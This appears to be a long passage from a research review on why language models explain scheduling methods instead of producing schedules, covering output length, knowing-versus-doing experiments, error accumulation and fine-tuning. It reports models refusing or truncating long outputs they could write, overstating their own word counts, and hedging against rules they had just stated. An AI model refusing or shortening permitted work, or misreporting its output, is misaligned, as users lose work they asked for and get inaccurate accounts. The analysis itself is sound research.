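At 8,192 words, o3-mini mostly refused, while o1-mini usually attempted part of the text. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B also refused much more often at this length. The Llama models had the lowest refusal rates at every length.

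The results for o3-mini are good evidence that a refusal need not reflect inability. When asked for exactly 4,096 English words, it wrote about 4% too many on average. When asked for 8,192, it wrote only about 1,640 on average, 80% too few, even though it had written more than twice that for the smaller request and its output limit was 100,000 tokens. Many other models fell far short without refusing, so a short text isn't always a refusal.

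The counts are rough because a program made them by searching each text for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I apologize" and "a single response", then separating the two types with a threshold of 100 words. A long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" would count as a refusal with attempt. The sentence that Lawsen quotes, about stopping to avoid excessive length, contains none of the listed phrases, so the program would miss it. An evaluator who wants to count abbreviated schedules would need a different list or human readers.

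Models also misjudge how much they have written. Zhang and colleagues asked them to add a word count to each text, and on long tasks the models typically wrote too little and overstated the count. Igbinedion and colleagues found similar overestimates in models whose output expressed concern about length.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) gives a further example, reporting five combinations of model and prompt drawn from GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and three prompts. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, and 988 when also told to be as thorough as possible. When asked for eight to ten items, it wrote slightly less with that instruction than without it. Ma and Liu also changed the randomness of the output between the two conditions, so the instruction alone may not explain even the large difference.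 The results illustrate that a model sometimes writes less than it can, but five cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

### How long a schedule is

A schedule for twenty jobs on twenty machines needs 400 lines, one for each operation. In the format used by Abgaryan's group, each line takes roughly 20 tokens, so the schedule takes about 8,000. That length is between those of the Tower of Hanoi move lists for nine and ten disks, and is roughly equal to 6,000 words of English. Several of the 2025 models began declining to write prose at about this length. A schedule for 100 jobs on 100 machines, the largest size in *SCHEDBench*, would take about 200,000 tokens in the same format, more than either limit that Lawsen considered.

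Shortening an answer also loses more information in scheduling than in Tower of Hanoi. A reader who knows the Hanoi method can reconstruct every missing move from "the pattern continues", but in a job shop the first few operations don't determine the rest. A response could specify the rest by naming an exact dispatching rule, including how to break ties, but "use Shortest Processing Time or Most Work Remaining" doesn't specify a single schedule. Even with an exact rule, the user would still have to calculate the schedule.

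Length doesn't plausibly explain why models describe the method instead of solving small instances. The three-job instance needs nine lines, or about 180 tokens. Two jobs on two machines need four lines, or about 80 tokens. The invented paragraph of advice in the first section is roughly as long, so a model saves no tokens by giving advice instead of a schedule. Yet Llama 3.1 8B reportedly managed only occasional partial solutions at this size.

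A model might still misjudge the length of a small task, for example because the word "scheduling" usually appears with large problems. Abgaryan and colleagues don't mention any complaints about length in the replies, but nobody can check without transcripts. An evaluator could test whether length is the cause by sending the same prompt with instances of 4, 9, 100 and 400 operations and counting the descriptive responses at each size. If it is, descriptions should be rare at four operations and become common as the schedule grows, so descriptions that are already common at four would mean the cause is something else.

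## Why a model may explain a method it does not carry out

A length limit can't explain why a model gives advice about an instance with four operations. Four other causes are plausible, and they would lead to different replies to a scheduling request.

| Possible cause | Expected reply | Effect of a larger instance |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of explaining | a description, perhaps with a fragment as illustration | small |
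| Explaining and executing are separate skills | a correct description, but an infeasible or poor schedule when pressed for one | depends on the skill |
| Small errors accumulate | a complete but infeasible schedule | steep rise in failures |
| Earlier choices can't be revised | a feasible but slow job-shop schedule; a partial or infeasible timetable | grows as choices interact |

Several of these causes can affect the same model. A model that describes a method out of habit might also be unable to carry it out, and a reader could not tell this from the description alone.

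### A habit of explaining

A model may explain a scheduling method out of habit learned from its training text. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers explain dispatching rules and recommend solvers, while complete schedules for particular factories mostly stay inside the software that made them. The training text would therefore contain far more explanations than schedules. For a model trained to continue text in a likely way, a request that mentions jobs, machines and makespan would resemble the start of an explanation.

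Preference training could strengthen a model's habit of explaining a method instead of carrying it out. A rater can judge a clear explanation in seconds, but checking a schedule with 400 operations by hand takes hours. If raters reward what looks helpful, they will tend to favor the explanation, especially over a schedule with a visible mistake.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but no known study tests either of them on combinatorial problems or counts the explanations and schedules in a training set. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) notes that even the way models encode such problems internally "remains largely unexplored". Some tests also give models little opportunity to explain a method instead of carrying it out. *SCHEDBench*, for example, uses an output-only prompt. When Jiang and colleagues compared general-purpose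 models with their own, they put a random feasible solution into each prompt and asked for a better one in exactly the same format.

Indirect evidence suggests that models copy the form of the text in front of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran long conversations in which models wrote out their working before each answer. When the researchers deleted the working from earlier replies, the models stopped writing any, although their abilities had not changed. Models may also copy the form of a solved example when the prompt contains one, as in GraphArena.

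If habit is the cause, descriptions should be common even for the smallest instances, and they should occur in models that can schedule well when asked differently. A direct test would give one model the same job-shop problems after its initial training on text, after instruction tuning and after preference training. The results would suggest that the habit came from the text if descriptions were common from the start, or from the raters if they became common only after preference training.

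### Explaining and executing as separate skills

A person who can state a dispatching rule can usually apply it, so readers tend to credit a model with the same ability. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when that inference is justified. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. People misinterpret concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions, together called a keystone, can rule out every common misunderstanding. If models misinterpret concepts in ways that people don't, a model can answer the keystone questions correctly and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the villages with nothing behind their façades.

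"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under given conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but it is scaled so that random guessing scores 100%, which means the models were wrong in about 27% of cases. In one exchange, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

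Part of this gap may come from the difficulty of the tasks. Even for people, constructing a game in which exactly one player has a dominant strategy takes more work than defining one. But difficulty is a hard way to explain the rhyme example. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better overall than the others, so writing out its reasoning did not automatically close the gap.

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes the stronger claim that the gap between explaining a method and carrying it out follows from the architecture of language models and the way developers train them. In the leading example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet gave the correct procedure when asked how to compare decimals. Zhang also discusses the "reversal curse", in which GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent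 only 33% of the time. In another example, many models from 2024 failed to work out that if Alice has four sisters and one brother, her brother has five sisters.

The argument has three parts:

- A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and training averages over all the token's uses. Asked to continue "9.11 is a", LLaMA2-7B produced "day" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". Such a mixture is a poor starting point for arithmetic.
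- Inside the model, the attention layers only combine information already in the text. Other layers have to supply the result of a calculation, and Zhang argues that training leads them to store familiar results instead of a general procedure.
- Predicting the next token treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication as two kinds of text. Nothing in the training requires the model to use one to produce the other.

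To support the last part, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a short story with the result. LLaMA2-7B's internal representations of the instructions clustered apart from those of the other two forms. This is weak evidence of separate abilities, because instructions and equations look very different as text, so their representations could differ even in a model that used the instructions to calculate. In the printed examples, the equation and the story also contain the same numbers and product.

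In the decimal example, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the two numbers correctly when it used them as an illustration while explaining the procedure, but got the same comparison wrong in another context. This looks more like a problem of context than a missing skill.

Zhang predicts that the gap between explaining a method and carrying it out "will persist across model families and scales" without a new architecture. The experiments cover models without tools or long written reasoning. Zhang expects reasoning models to have similar limits but leaves the test to future work. The planning results of 2026 amount to such a test. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled the best classical planners. Corrêa and colleagues also recorded a valid 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for a lift problem, where an error in any step could have invalidated the plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*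 (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of smaller planning problems, two of them with disguised names. Connecting it to a formal planning system barely changed its results, although the same system helped GPT-5.4 a great deal.

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on models' ability to carry out procedures they can explain, since Zhang describes reasoning models as having the same transformer architecture. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim, that models carry out long procedures badly when they must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

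If explaining a method and carrying it out are separate skills, a model that has only the first would give a good explanation and a bad schedule. It would give the explanation alone only if the request sounded like a question about method. Zhang suggests that different wordings activate different parts of what the model has learned, so "optimize schedule" might produce an explanation, while "list nine start times" would produce an attempt.

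### Three experiments on knowing and doing

Several experiments score a model's reasoning and its action separately. They all test decisions made one at a time, not complete schedules, but they help show where a model fails to carry out a correct method.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a game with several buttons, known as a multi-armed bandit. Each button pays a random reward around its own hidden average, and the player has 50 presses. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, balances the two aims with a score for each button. In a common version, the score after t presses is

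x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the button's average reward so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed it. The square root is large for rarely pressed buttons, and untried buttons come first. The player always presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, play 64 games in which it had to write out this rule, compute the scores and then choose a button. They counted the reasoning as correct if the model's calculation gave the right button the highest score. They counted the press as optimal if the model chose that button, and as greedy if it chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but after correct reasoning, only 21% of the presses were optimal and 58% were greedy.

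The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%. The percentages in the main text may be shares of all presses, in which case the optimal share after correct reasoning would be 21/87, or 24%. Either way, the model pressed the button it had just identified as best at most about a quarter of the time.

The scoring suggests a narrower problem than a general failure to act on a correct calculation. A greedy press differs from an optimal one only when the best-scoring button is untried, so most of the gap comes from a failure to try new buttons. In another experiment, the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start, and Gemma2 27B then performed almost as well as UCB. The program also replaced unreadable replies with random presses, so a reply that only described the method would have been recorded as an odd choice of button.

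Schmied and colleagues then trained the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. The models wrote their own reasoning, earned the reward of the button they pressed, and lost 5 points when the program could not read an action. After training, both versions earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play, and the smaller one tried 12% more of the buttons. The researchers conclude that the training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they had measured that gap on the untrained 27-billion-parameter version, so the improved play supports their conclusion only indirectly.

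When the history in the prompt repeated one button many times, the 2-billion-parameter version pressed that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time. When there were few repetitions, reinforcement learning reduced the small model's copying from 70% to 35%. The result shows that a small model can repeat a frequent action even when another would be more useful, and the models in the original job-shop reports were also small. However, the repeated pattern here was in the prompt, not in the training text.

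Newer models also fail to act well on correct diagnoses. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affect costs, and the model sees only noisy symptoms of them. Each week it must write down what it thinks is happening and place an order.

A high total cost could mean that the model misread the symptoms or that it read them correctly and ordered badly. To separate the two, Deb and Krishnan built a reference player that receives exactly the same information. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest of a small set of actions. A simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores all symptoms provides the lower mark. The skill score is

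(cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player),

so 0 means no better than ignoring the symptoms and 1 means as good as the reference. In one simulation, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill | Stockouts, problem named | Stockouts, problem missed |
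|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems about equally well, typically within a week, but their costs differed enormously. Two of them would have done better on average by ignoring the symptoms. Stockouts were more common when a model had named a problem. Deb and Krishnan's explanation is that stock is most likely to run out in the weeks bad enough to notice, which is more plausible than the idea that naming a problem makes things worse.

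The models made opposite errors. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port but ordered nothing, even though its warehouse was empty, because it counted 104 units stuck behind the blockage as usable supply. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a two-week canal closure but bought so much protection that the fees and surplus stock outlasted the closure.

Some of the lost skill comes from missing information rather than a failure to act. The reference player is given the true probabilities, such as how long congestion tends to last, while the models get only a description in words. A model can identify the congestion correctly and still have a poor idea of how long it will last. The experiment shows that a correct diagnosis is not enough for a good order, but "knowing" the problem here means only naming it, and an expert would need to know more.

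Claude's order in the blocked-port case matched its written reasoning, but that reasoning went wrong between the diagnosis and the decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, finds that most of the gap between reasoning and action in simulated poker also arises before the decision is stated. Before acting, the models had to state their chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay, a rule for comparing the two, and a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%.

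The measured gap between words and actions depends heavily on how a program identifies the stated decision. When Wang's program guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning instead of reading a labelled line, it found a mismatch in 26% of Haiku's decisions. Reasoning often mentions several options before settling on one, and the program picked the wrong phrase. Parsing errors may therefore account for part of the large gaps that some studies report.

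Of the 653 wrong poker decisions by Haiku that Wang could analyse, 38% started from a bad estimate of the chance of winning and 29% were close calls. In the remaining 33%, the model stated acceptable numbers and the correct rule, then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when 16.7% was required and repeated a rule that meant it should raise, but decided only to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the errors where the conclusion didn't follow, 99.5% were too cautious. Errors of this kind made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's total.

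Random errors in comparing numbers would go in both directions, so Wang attributes the pattern partly to hedging. Adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model can fail to carry out a rule it has just stated because of how it answers, rather than because it lacks the ability. A scheduling reply that ends with "the best choice depends on your priorities" could have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this.

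The three experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. Gemma2 went from scores to a button press without stating a decision, so its failure may also lie in drawing a conclusion from the scores. The model still acted in all three experiments, so they help explain why a model with a correct method writes a bad schedule, but not why it writes no schedule at all.

### Small errors in long schedules

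A schedule can also fail because the model makes occasional mistakes while following a correct method. If it gets each operation right independently with probability p, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. For a shop with 20 jobs and 20 machines, n is 400. The whole schedule is then right about 2% of the time at p = 0.99 and 67% of the time at p = 0.999.

| Operations | 99% accuracy on each | 99.9% on each | 99.99% on each |
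|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 9 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% |

Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. This is about ln s / ln p, where p is the model's accuracy on a single step. For a success rate of one half, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy, which a short test could easily miss, makes the feasible schedule ten times longer.

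"Right" has to mean that the operation breaks no rule, because some errors are harmless. If a model calculates that Job 0 leaves M0 at 193 instead of 183 and starts its next operation at 193, the machine stands idle for ten minutes but the schedule stays feasible. If it calculates 173 and starts the operation then, the job is on two machines at once and the schedule is infeasible.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. Without written working, even Qwen3-32B's chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 steps, far lower than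 if its accuracy had stayed near-perfect at every step.

Accuracy fell partly because the conversation got longer and partly because the models' own mistakes stayed in it. The researchers showed this by replacing earlier answers with artificial ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often models got the hundredth step wrong. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse after one with errors. In a schedule, one wrong start time could therefore make the next one more likely to be wrong, even when the two operations share no machine or job.

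The formula can also underestimate the share of feasible schedules when errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors in half of its schedules and gets 2% of the operations wrong in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, and the formula predicts that 2% of its schedules are feasible, but at least half are.

Published averages can hide differences between models and between tasks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models for short texts that obey up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight rules, the models kept each rule 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different rules are almost uncorrelated within a model, and concludes that the rates multiply. But 0.41⁸ is only 0.08%, about 70 times lower than the observed 5.7%.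 The likely reason is that the average mixes strong and weak models as well as easy and hard rules. For example, if one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another 2%, they average 41% per rule, but the first keeps all eight 17% of the time and the second almost never, which averages to 8%. Using pⁿ to predict feasibility therefore requires measuring p, the rate of keeping each rule, for one model on one type of problem.

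Self-correction changes the calculation most. If a model that is 99% accurate on each operation finds and repairs nine errors out of ten, its accuracy effectively rises to 99.9%, and its success rate on 400 operations rises from 2% to 67%. Correction helped less in Vasileva's tests, where letting models revise their texts, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed them to handle only one or two more rules.

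If errors accumulated from step to step, a model would produce complete but infeasible schedules, and its failure rate would rise steeply as instances grew. Accumulated errors can't explain why a model describes a method instead of producing a schedule, and they don't explain failure on tiny instances well. To fail nine times in ten on four operations, a model would have to get each operation right only 56% of the time, so it could barely perform a single step.

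### Choices that cannot be taken back

How much a model loses by writing its answer in one pass, without revising, depends on the problem. In a job shop without a deadline, a model that writes each job's operations in order can always complete a partial schedule by adding the remaining operations after everything else has finished. An early mistake therefore lengthens the schedule but doesn't break a rule, so a model that can't revise should produce feasible but slow schedules, like the invented 701-minute one.

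A partly filled timetable can be impossible to complete even though it breaks no rules. Suppose three exams, A, B and C, must fit into two periods, and B shares students with both A and C. If a model writes "A in period 1, C in period 2", B will clash with an exam in either period. The model can then write an infeasible timetable or leave B out. The solution is to put A and C in the same period, which requires looking ahead to B before placing C.

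A reasoning model can still move C in its working before it gives the final answer. It can also use the working to store information. For a job shop, it can list when each machine becomes free and update the list after every operation, so it doesn't have to reconstruct those times from the schedule.

There is a mathematical reason to expect written intermediate steps to have a large effect. A language model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. According to a theorem by Li and colleagues, which Zhang cites, such a model can in principle use T intermediate steps to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems, those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The theorem shows only that suitable models exist, and training may not find them, but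 experiments also suggest that the effect is large.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many listed numbers in a single reply and measured the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers without written working. When models wrote out their working, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Scheduling leaves less room for error than addition, because numbers can be added in any order while most start times depend on earlier ones. In the button game, all three Gemma2 models also tried more of the ten buttons when they reasoned in writing, going from only a quarter to between 40% and 65%.

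Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 in planning, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Long reasoning can also use up a model's token limit. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer working on problems with meaningless names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that runs out of tokens this way leaves a missing answer, as in ConstraintBench.

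Reasoning helps with both bookkeeping and revision, so an improvement from turning it on doesn't show which of the two was the obstacle. To find out, an evaluator could run one model with and without reasoning on job shops that have no deadline and on tight timetables of similar length. Better bookkeeping should raise the feasibility rate on both. If the rate rose only on the timetables, while the job-shop schedules were already feasible without reasoning and only became shorter with it, the obstacle was the model's inability to take back a choice.

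## What fine-tuning shows about ability

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on solved examples of one task, whereas written reasoning changes how a model works on one request. Two research groups have fine-tuned small language models to solve scheduling problems, which gives a rough before-and-after test. After fine-tuning, the models, which have 4 to 9 billion parameters, could write feasible schedules. It is harder to establish what they could do before, because the training used 120,000 examples or more and may have taught them the skill.

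### Training on solved job shops

Both groups used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices, or tables of numbers. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, the trained model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only A and B. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 64, A and B together contain about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training on each example raises the probability that the model gives to the solver's answer, one token at a time.

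In 2024, Abgaryan and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-Mini, the model that had replied with general descriptions, on about 120,000 instances solved by OR-Tools. Training took about 242 hours on one graphics card. They tested the model on about 1,000 new problems with up to nine jobs and nine machines, sampling ten answers to each. The mean gap was 8.92%, and at least a quarter of the gaps were zero.

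The comparison model was L2D, an earlier neural network built for job shops. It had a mean gap of 13.01% with one attempt per problem and 5.98% with ten, so Phi-3 beat it only when Phi-3 had ten attempts and L2D had one. The feasibility rate after training is unknown because the results table omits the count mentioned in its caption.

For *Starjob*, Abgaryan and colleagues trained the compressed Llama 3.1 8B on about 130,000 instances, including about 1,000 larger than twenty jobs and twenty machines. Training took about 70 hours, again on one card. They tested the model on problems with 15 to 50 jobs from the Taillard set, a standard collection from 1993. The model wrote 20 schedules for each problem, and a program discarded the infeasible ones and kept the shortest of the rest.

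| Method | Average gap, Taillard problems |
|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 21.69% |
| RASCL, a later neural method | 25.16% |
| L2D | 29.54% |
| Most Operations Remaining, best of four dispatching rules | 42.99% |
| Shortest Processing Time | 60.57% |

The size of the trained model's lead over dispatching rules depends on how the rules are implemented. On the problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, *Starjob* reports a gap of 54.6% for Shortest Processing Time, but Jiang and colleagues ran the same rule on the same set and got 25.8%. The two programs must differ in some detail, such as how they break ties or when they allow a machine to wait. The trained model's gap of 19.3% is a modest improvement on the lower figure. The two papers' results for L2D are closer to each other, so the comparison with L2D is safer.

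### Writing out the sums

The trained models write the arithmetic for every operation into the schedule as "start + duration -> end". An example from *Starjob* is "J2-M2: 193+74 -> 267".

This format records the end times that the model needs to schedule later operations. Job 2 can start on M2 only after it leaves M0 at 78 and Job 1 leaves M2 at 193. Both times are already at the ends of earlier lines, "0+78 -> 78" and "0+193 -> 193", so the model has to find them, copy the larger one and do one addition. If the schedule listed only start times, the model would have to work out both end times again without writing them down.

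Abgaryan and colleagues measured the effect by comparing models trained with and without the sums. The percentages are the approximate shares of the 8-billion-parameter model's schedules that were feasible.

| Jobs × machines | Without sums | With sums |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 8% | 9.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 8% | 10.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 1% | 12.1% |
| 12 × 12 | 4% | 39.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 1% | 14.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 1.5% | 17.4% |
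| 30 × 30 | not available | 30.5% |
| 50 × 20 | 1% | 14.6% |

Even with the sums, most single attempts failed. The benchmark results look much better because the model had 20 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one feasible schedule is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. At 15 × 15, this chance is about 96% with the sums and 18% without them. With the sums, a user who asked only once, as people usually do, would still get an infeasible schedule about six times in seven.

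The 30 × 30 schedules, with 900 operations each, were feasible three times as often as the 5 × 5 schedules, with 25, whereas accumulating errors would make larger schedules fail more often. Small instances may have had a separate problem, or the estimates may come from very few instances; the paper gives no sample sizes. The comparison may also involve more than the sums, because its caption calls the alternative the standard matrix format, which lays out the whole problem differently.

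The gain from about 1% to 14% at 15 × 15 is still large enough to be evidence about causes. Both versions of the model learned from complete schedules, so both were trained to write schedules instead of advice. If a habit of describing methods had been the only obstacle, the version without sums should have done well. Its near-total failure suggests that the model also had trouble carrying out the method, and the other version's gain suggests that writing intermediate results helped. However, the paper doesn't break the failures down by type, so some could be unreadable replies.

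A Llama model with 1 billion parameters failed completely, according to the table's caption, and the table lists "N/A" for all its feasibility rates. The kind of failure matters a good deal here, but the paper gives no examples to show whether the model wrote overlapping schedules, unreadable text or more general advice.

### Seven problems and a reward for each rule

Jiang and colleagues published a broader study in September 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, separately on each of seven problems:

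- the shortest tour through a set of cities;
- orienteering, where a traveller collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit;
- vehicle routing, where trucks of limited capacity serve customers;
- the largest independent set, a group of points in a network with no links between them;
- the smallest vertex cover;
- the permutation flow shop;
- the job shop.

They generated 500,000 instances of each problem and used a specialised solver to produce good answers. The prompts also contained hints that a simple rule would use, such as each city's two nearest neighbours or each job's two shortest operations. Supervised training on job-shop problems took about 65 hours on one H100, a faster card than the one Abgaryan's group used.

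The table shows feasibility rates. The second column gives the lowest and highest rates among ten models that were not fine-tuned, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The last column gives the rate for the best of eight answers from the fully trained model.

| Problem | Ten untrained models | Supervised training | Plus reinforcement learning | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
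| Shortest tour | 20–91% | 89% | 91% | 100% |
| Orienteering | 8–80% | 54% | 92% | 100% |
| Vehicle routing | 3–61% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| Independent set | 1–82% | 80% | 83% | 94% |
| Vertex cover | 2–47% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Flow shop | 58–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Job shop | 5–53% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On job shops, GPT-4o gave feasible answers in 7% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5% and Qwen2.5-72B in 53%. These baselines are out of date, since GPT-5.5 makes feasible schedules for nearly all the job shops in *SCHEDBench*. However, the thirteen models tested there averaged only 14.8% with all three wording changes.

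The flow-shop scores are high because a valid answer is simple. Every job visits the machines in the same sequence, and every machine processes the jobs in the same order, so the answer is a single list of jobs. Any list that contains each job once is feasible. Nine of the ten untrained models scored between 73% and 100%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 58%. Some failures may come from inconsistent numbering. In the printed example, the six jobs are numbered 0 to 5 in the hints but 1 to 6 in the solution.

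The job-shop format is also much easier than Abgaryan's. The model lists the order of jobs on each machine and states the makespan, but gives no start times. For the three-job instance, the optimal answer would be [[2, 0, 1], [0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 0]], and a program could calculate the start times from it. Jobs can't overlap on a machine in this format, so a readable answer can fail only if a list omits or repeats a job, or if the orders make jobs wait for one another in a circle.

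Such circles are easy to avoid by using the same job order on every machine. With the order 2, 0, 1, the three-job instance has a slow but feasible schedule of 1,039 minutes. An untrained model could also have copied the random feasible solution in its prompt. The difficulty of search therefore can't explain the low baseline scores. These scores also can't be compared directly with the feasibility rates in *Starjob*, where the model had to get every start time right.

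The trained model's answers were feasible and also close to the solver's in quality. Its average job-shop gap was 11.0% after supervised training and 8.2% with the full method, compared with 98% for GPT-4o's few feasible answers. A model that had only learned to repeat one order could not have come this close.

The result depends on the starting model. The same supervised training brought Gemma-2-9B to 99% feasibility on job-shop problems but Llama 3.1 8B to only 69%. Adding reinforcement learning and allowing eight attempts raised Llama to 80%. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a single run might do somewhat worse.

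#### Why imitation oversteps limits

After supervised training, feasibility rates were still below 60% on two problems. In orienteering, routes were often slightly too long, and in vehicle routing, trucks carried slightly too much. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour over-greedy because the model breaks a limit by a small margin and gains a better objective value.

Such errors survive fine-tuning because the training loss has no term for distance or capacity. For a solver's answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is −Σ log P(yᵢ | problem, earlier tokens), which measures how well the model predicts the solver's text. A good orienteering route uses most of the permitted distance, so adding one more stop can push it over the limit and make the whole answer infeasible, even though the extra stop changes only a few tokens.

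In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each problem and a program scored them. The feasibility score is a sum of separate rewards. For a job shop, these are 0.2 for a readable format, 0.2 for scheduling every job, 0.2 for avoiding machine conflicts and 0.4 for keeping each job's operations in order. An unreadable reply scores 0, so a descriptive response would earn less than any readable schedule. In orienteering, the distance limit is worth 0.5 because models break it easily.

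A further reward of 1/(1 + gap) favours good solutions in problems that minimise something. A gap of 10% earns 0.91 and a gap of 100% earns 0.5. The method then compares each total reward R with the other answers in its group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose four of eight schedules keep every rule and score 1.0 for feasibility, while the other four break only the order rule and score 0.6. If we ignore solution quality, the mean score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the feasible schedules get A = 1 and the others get A = −1.

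This stage used at most 3,200 instances per problem, less than 1% of the number used for supervised training. It raised feasibility from 54% to 92% in orienteering and from 59% to 80% in vehicle routing. Measurements of the remaining margin showed that routes had moved back within their limits. Average gaps rose by about two percentage points on both problems, which Jiang and colleagues attribute mainly to the average now including newly feasible answers.

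Such a large gain from so few instances suggests that the model was already close to producing feasible answers. On job shops, where feasibility was already 100%, reinforcement learning barely changed the gap.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

These experiments show that a small language model can write good schedules token by token, without calling a solver, so the architecture doesn't prevent it. But they don't show that fine-tuning only brought out an ability the model already had.

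Neither study reports a feasibility rate for its models before training, so readers can't calculate how much fine-tuning changed it. Abgaryan's group described the untrained models without counting anything. Jiang and colleagues compared their trained Qwen2.5-7B with ten other models but published no result for Qwen2.5-7B before training.

LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged, but it adds enough new ones to hold a new skill, so the ability need not have been there before fine-tuning. In Jiang's study, the addition made up 2.08% of the parameters, or roughly 150 million for a model of this size. The March 2025 version of *Starjob* by Abgaryan and colleagues reports that L2D, a neural network with no training on language, takes 68.3 hours to train, about as long as fine-tuning Llama. That much training can evidently teach scheduling to a network that starts with no knowledge of it.

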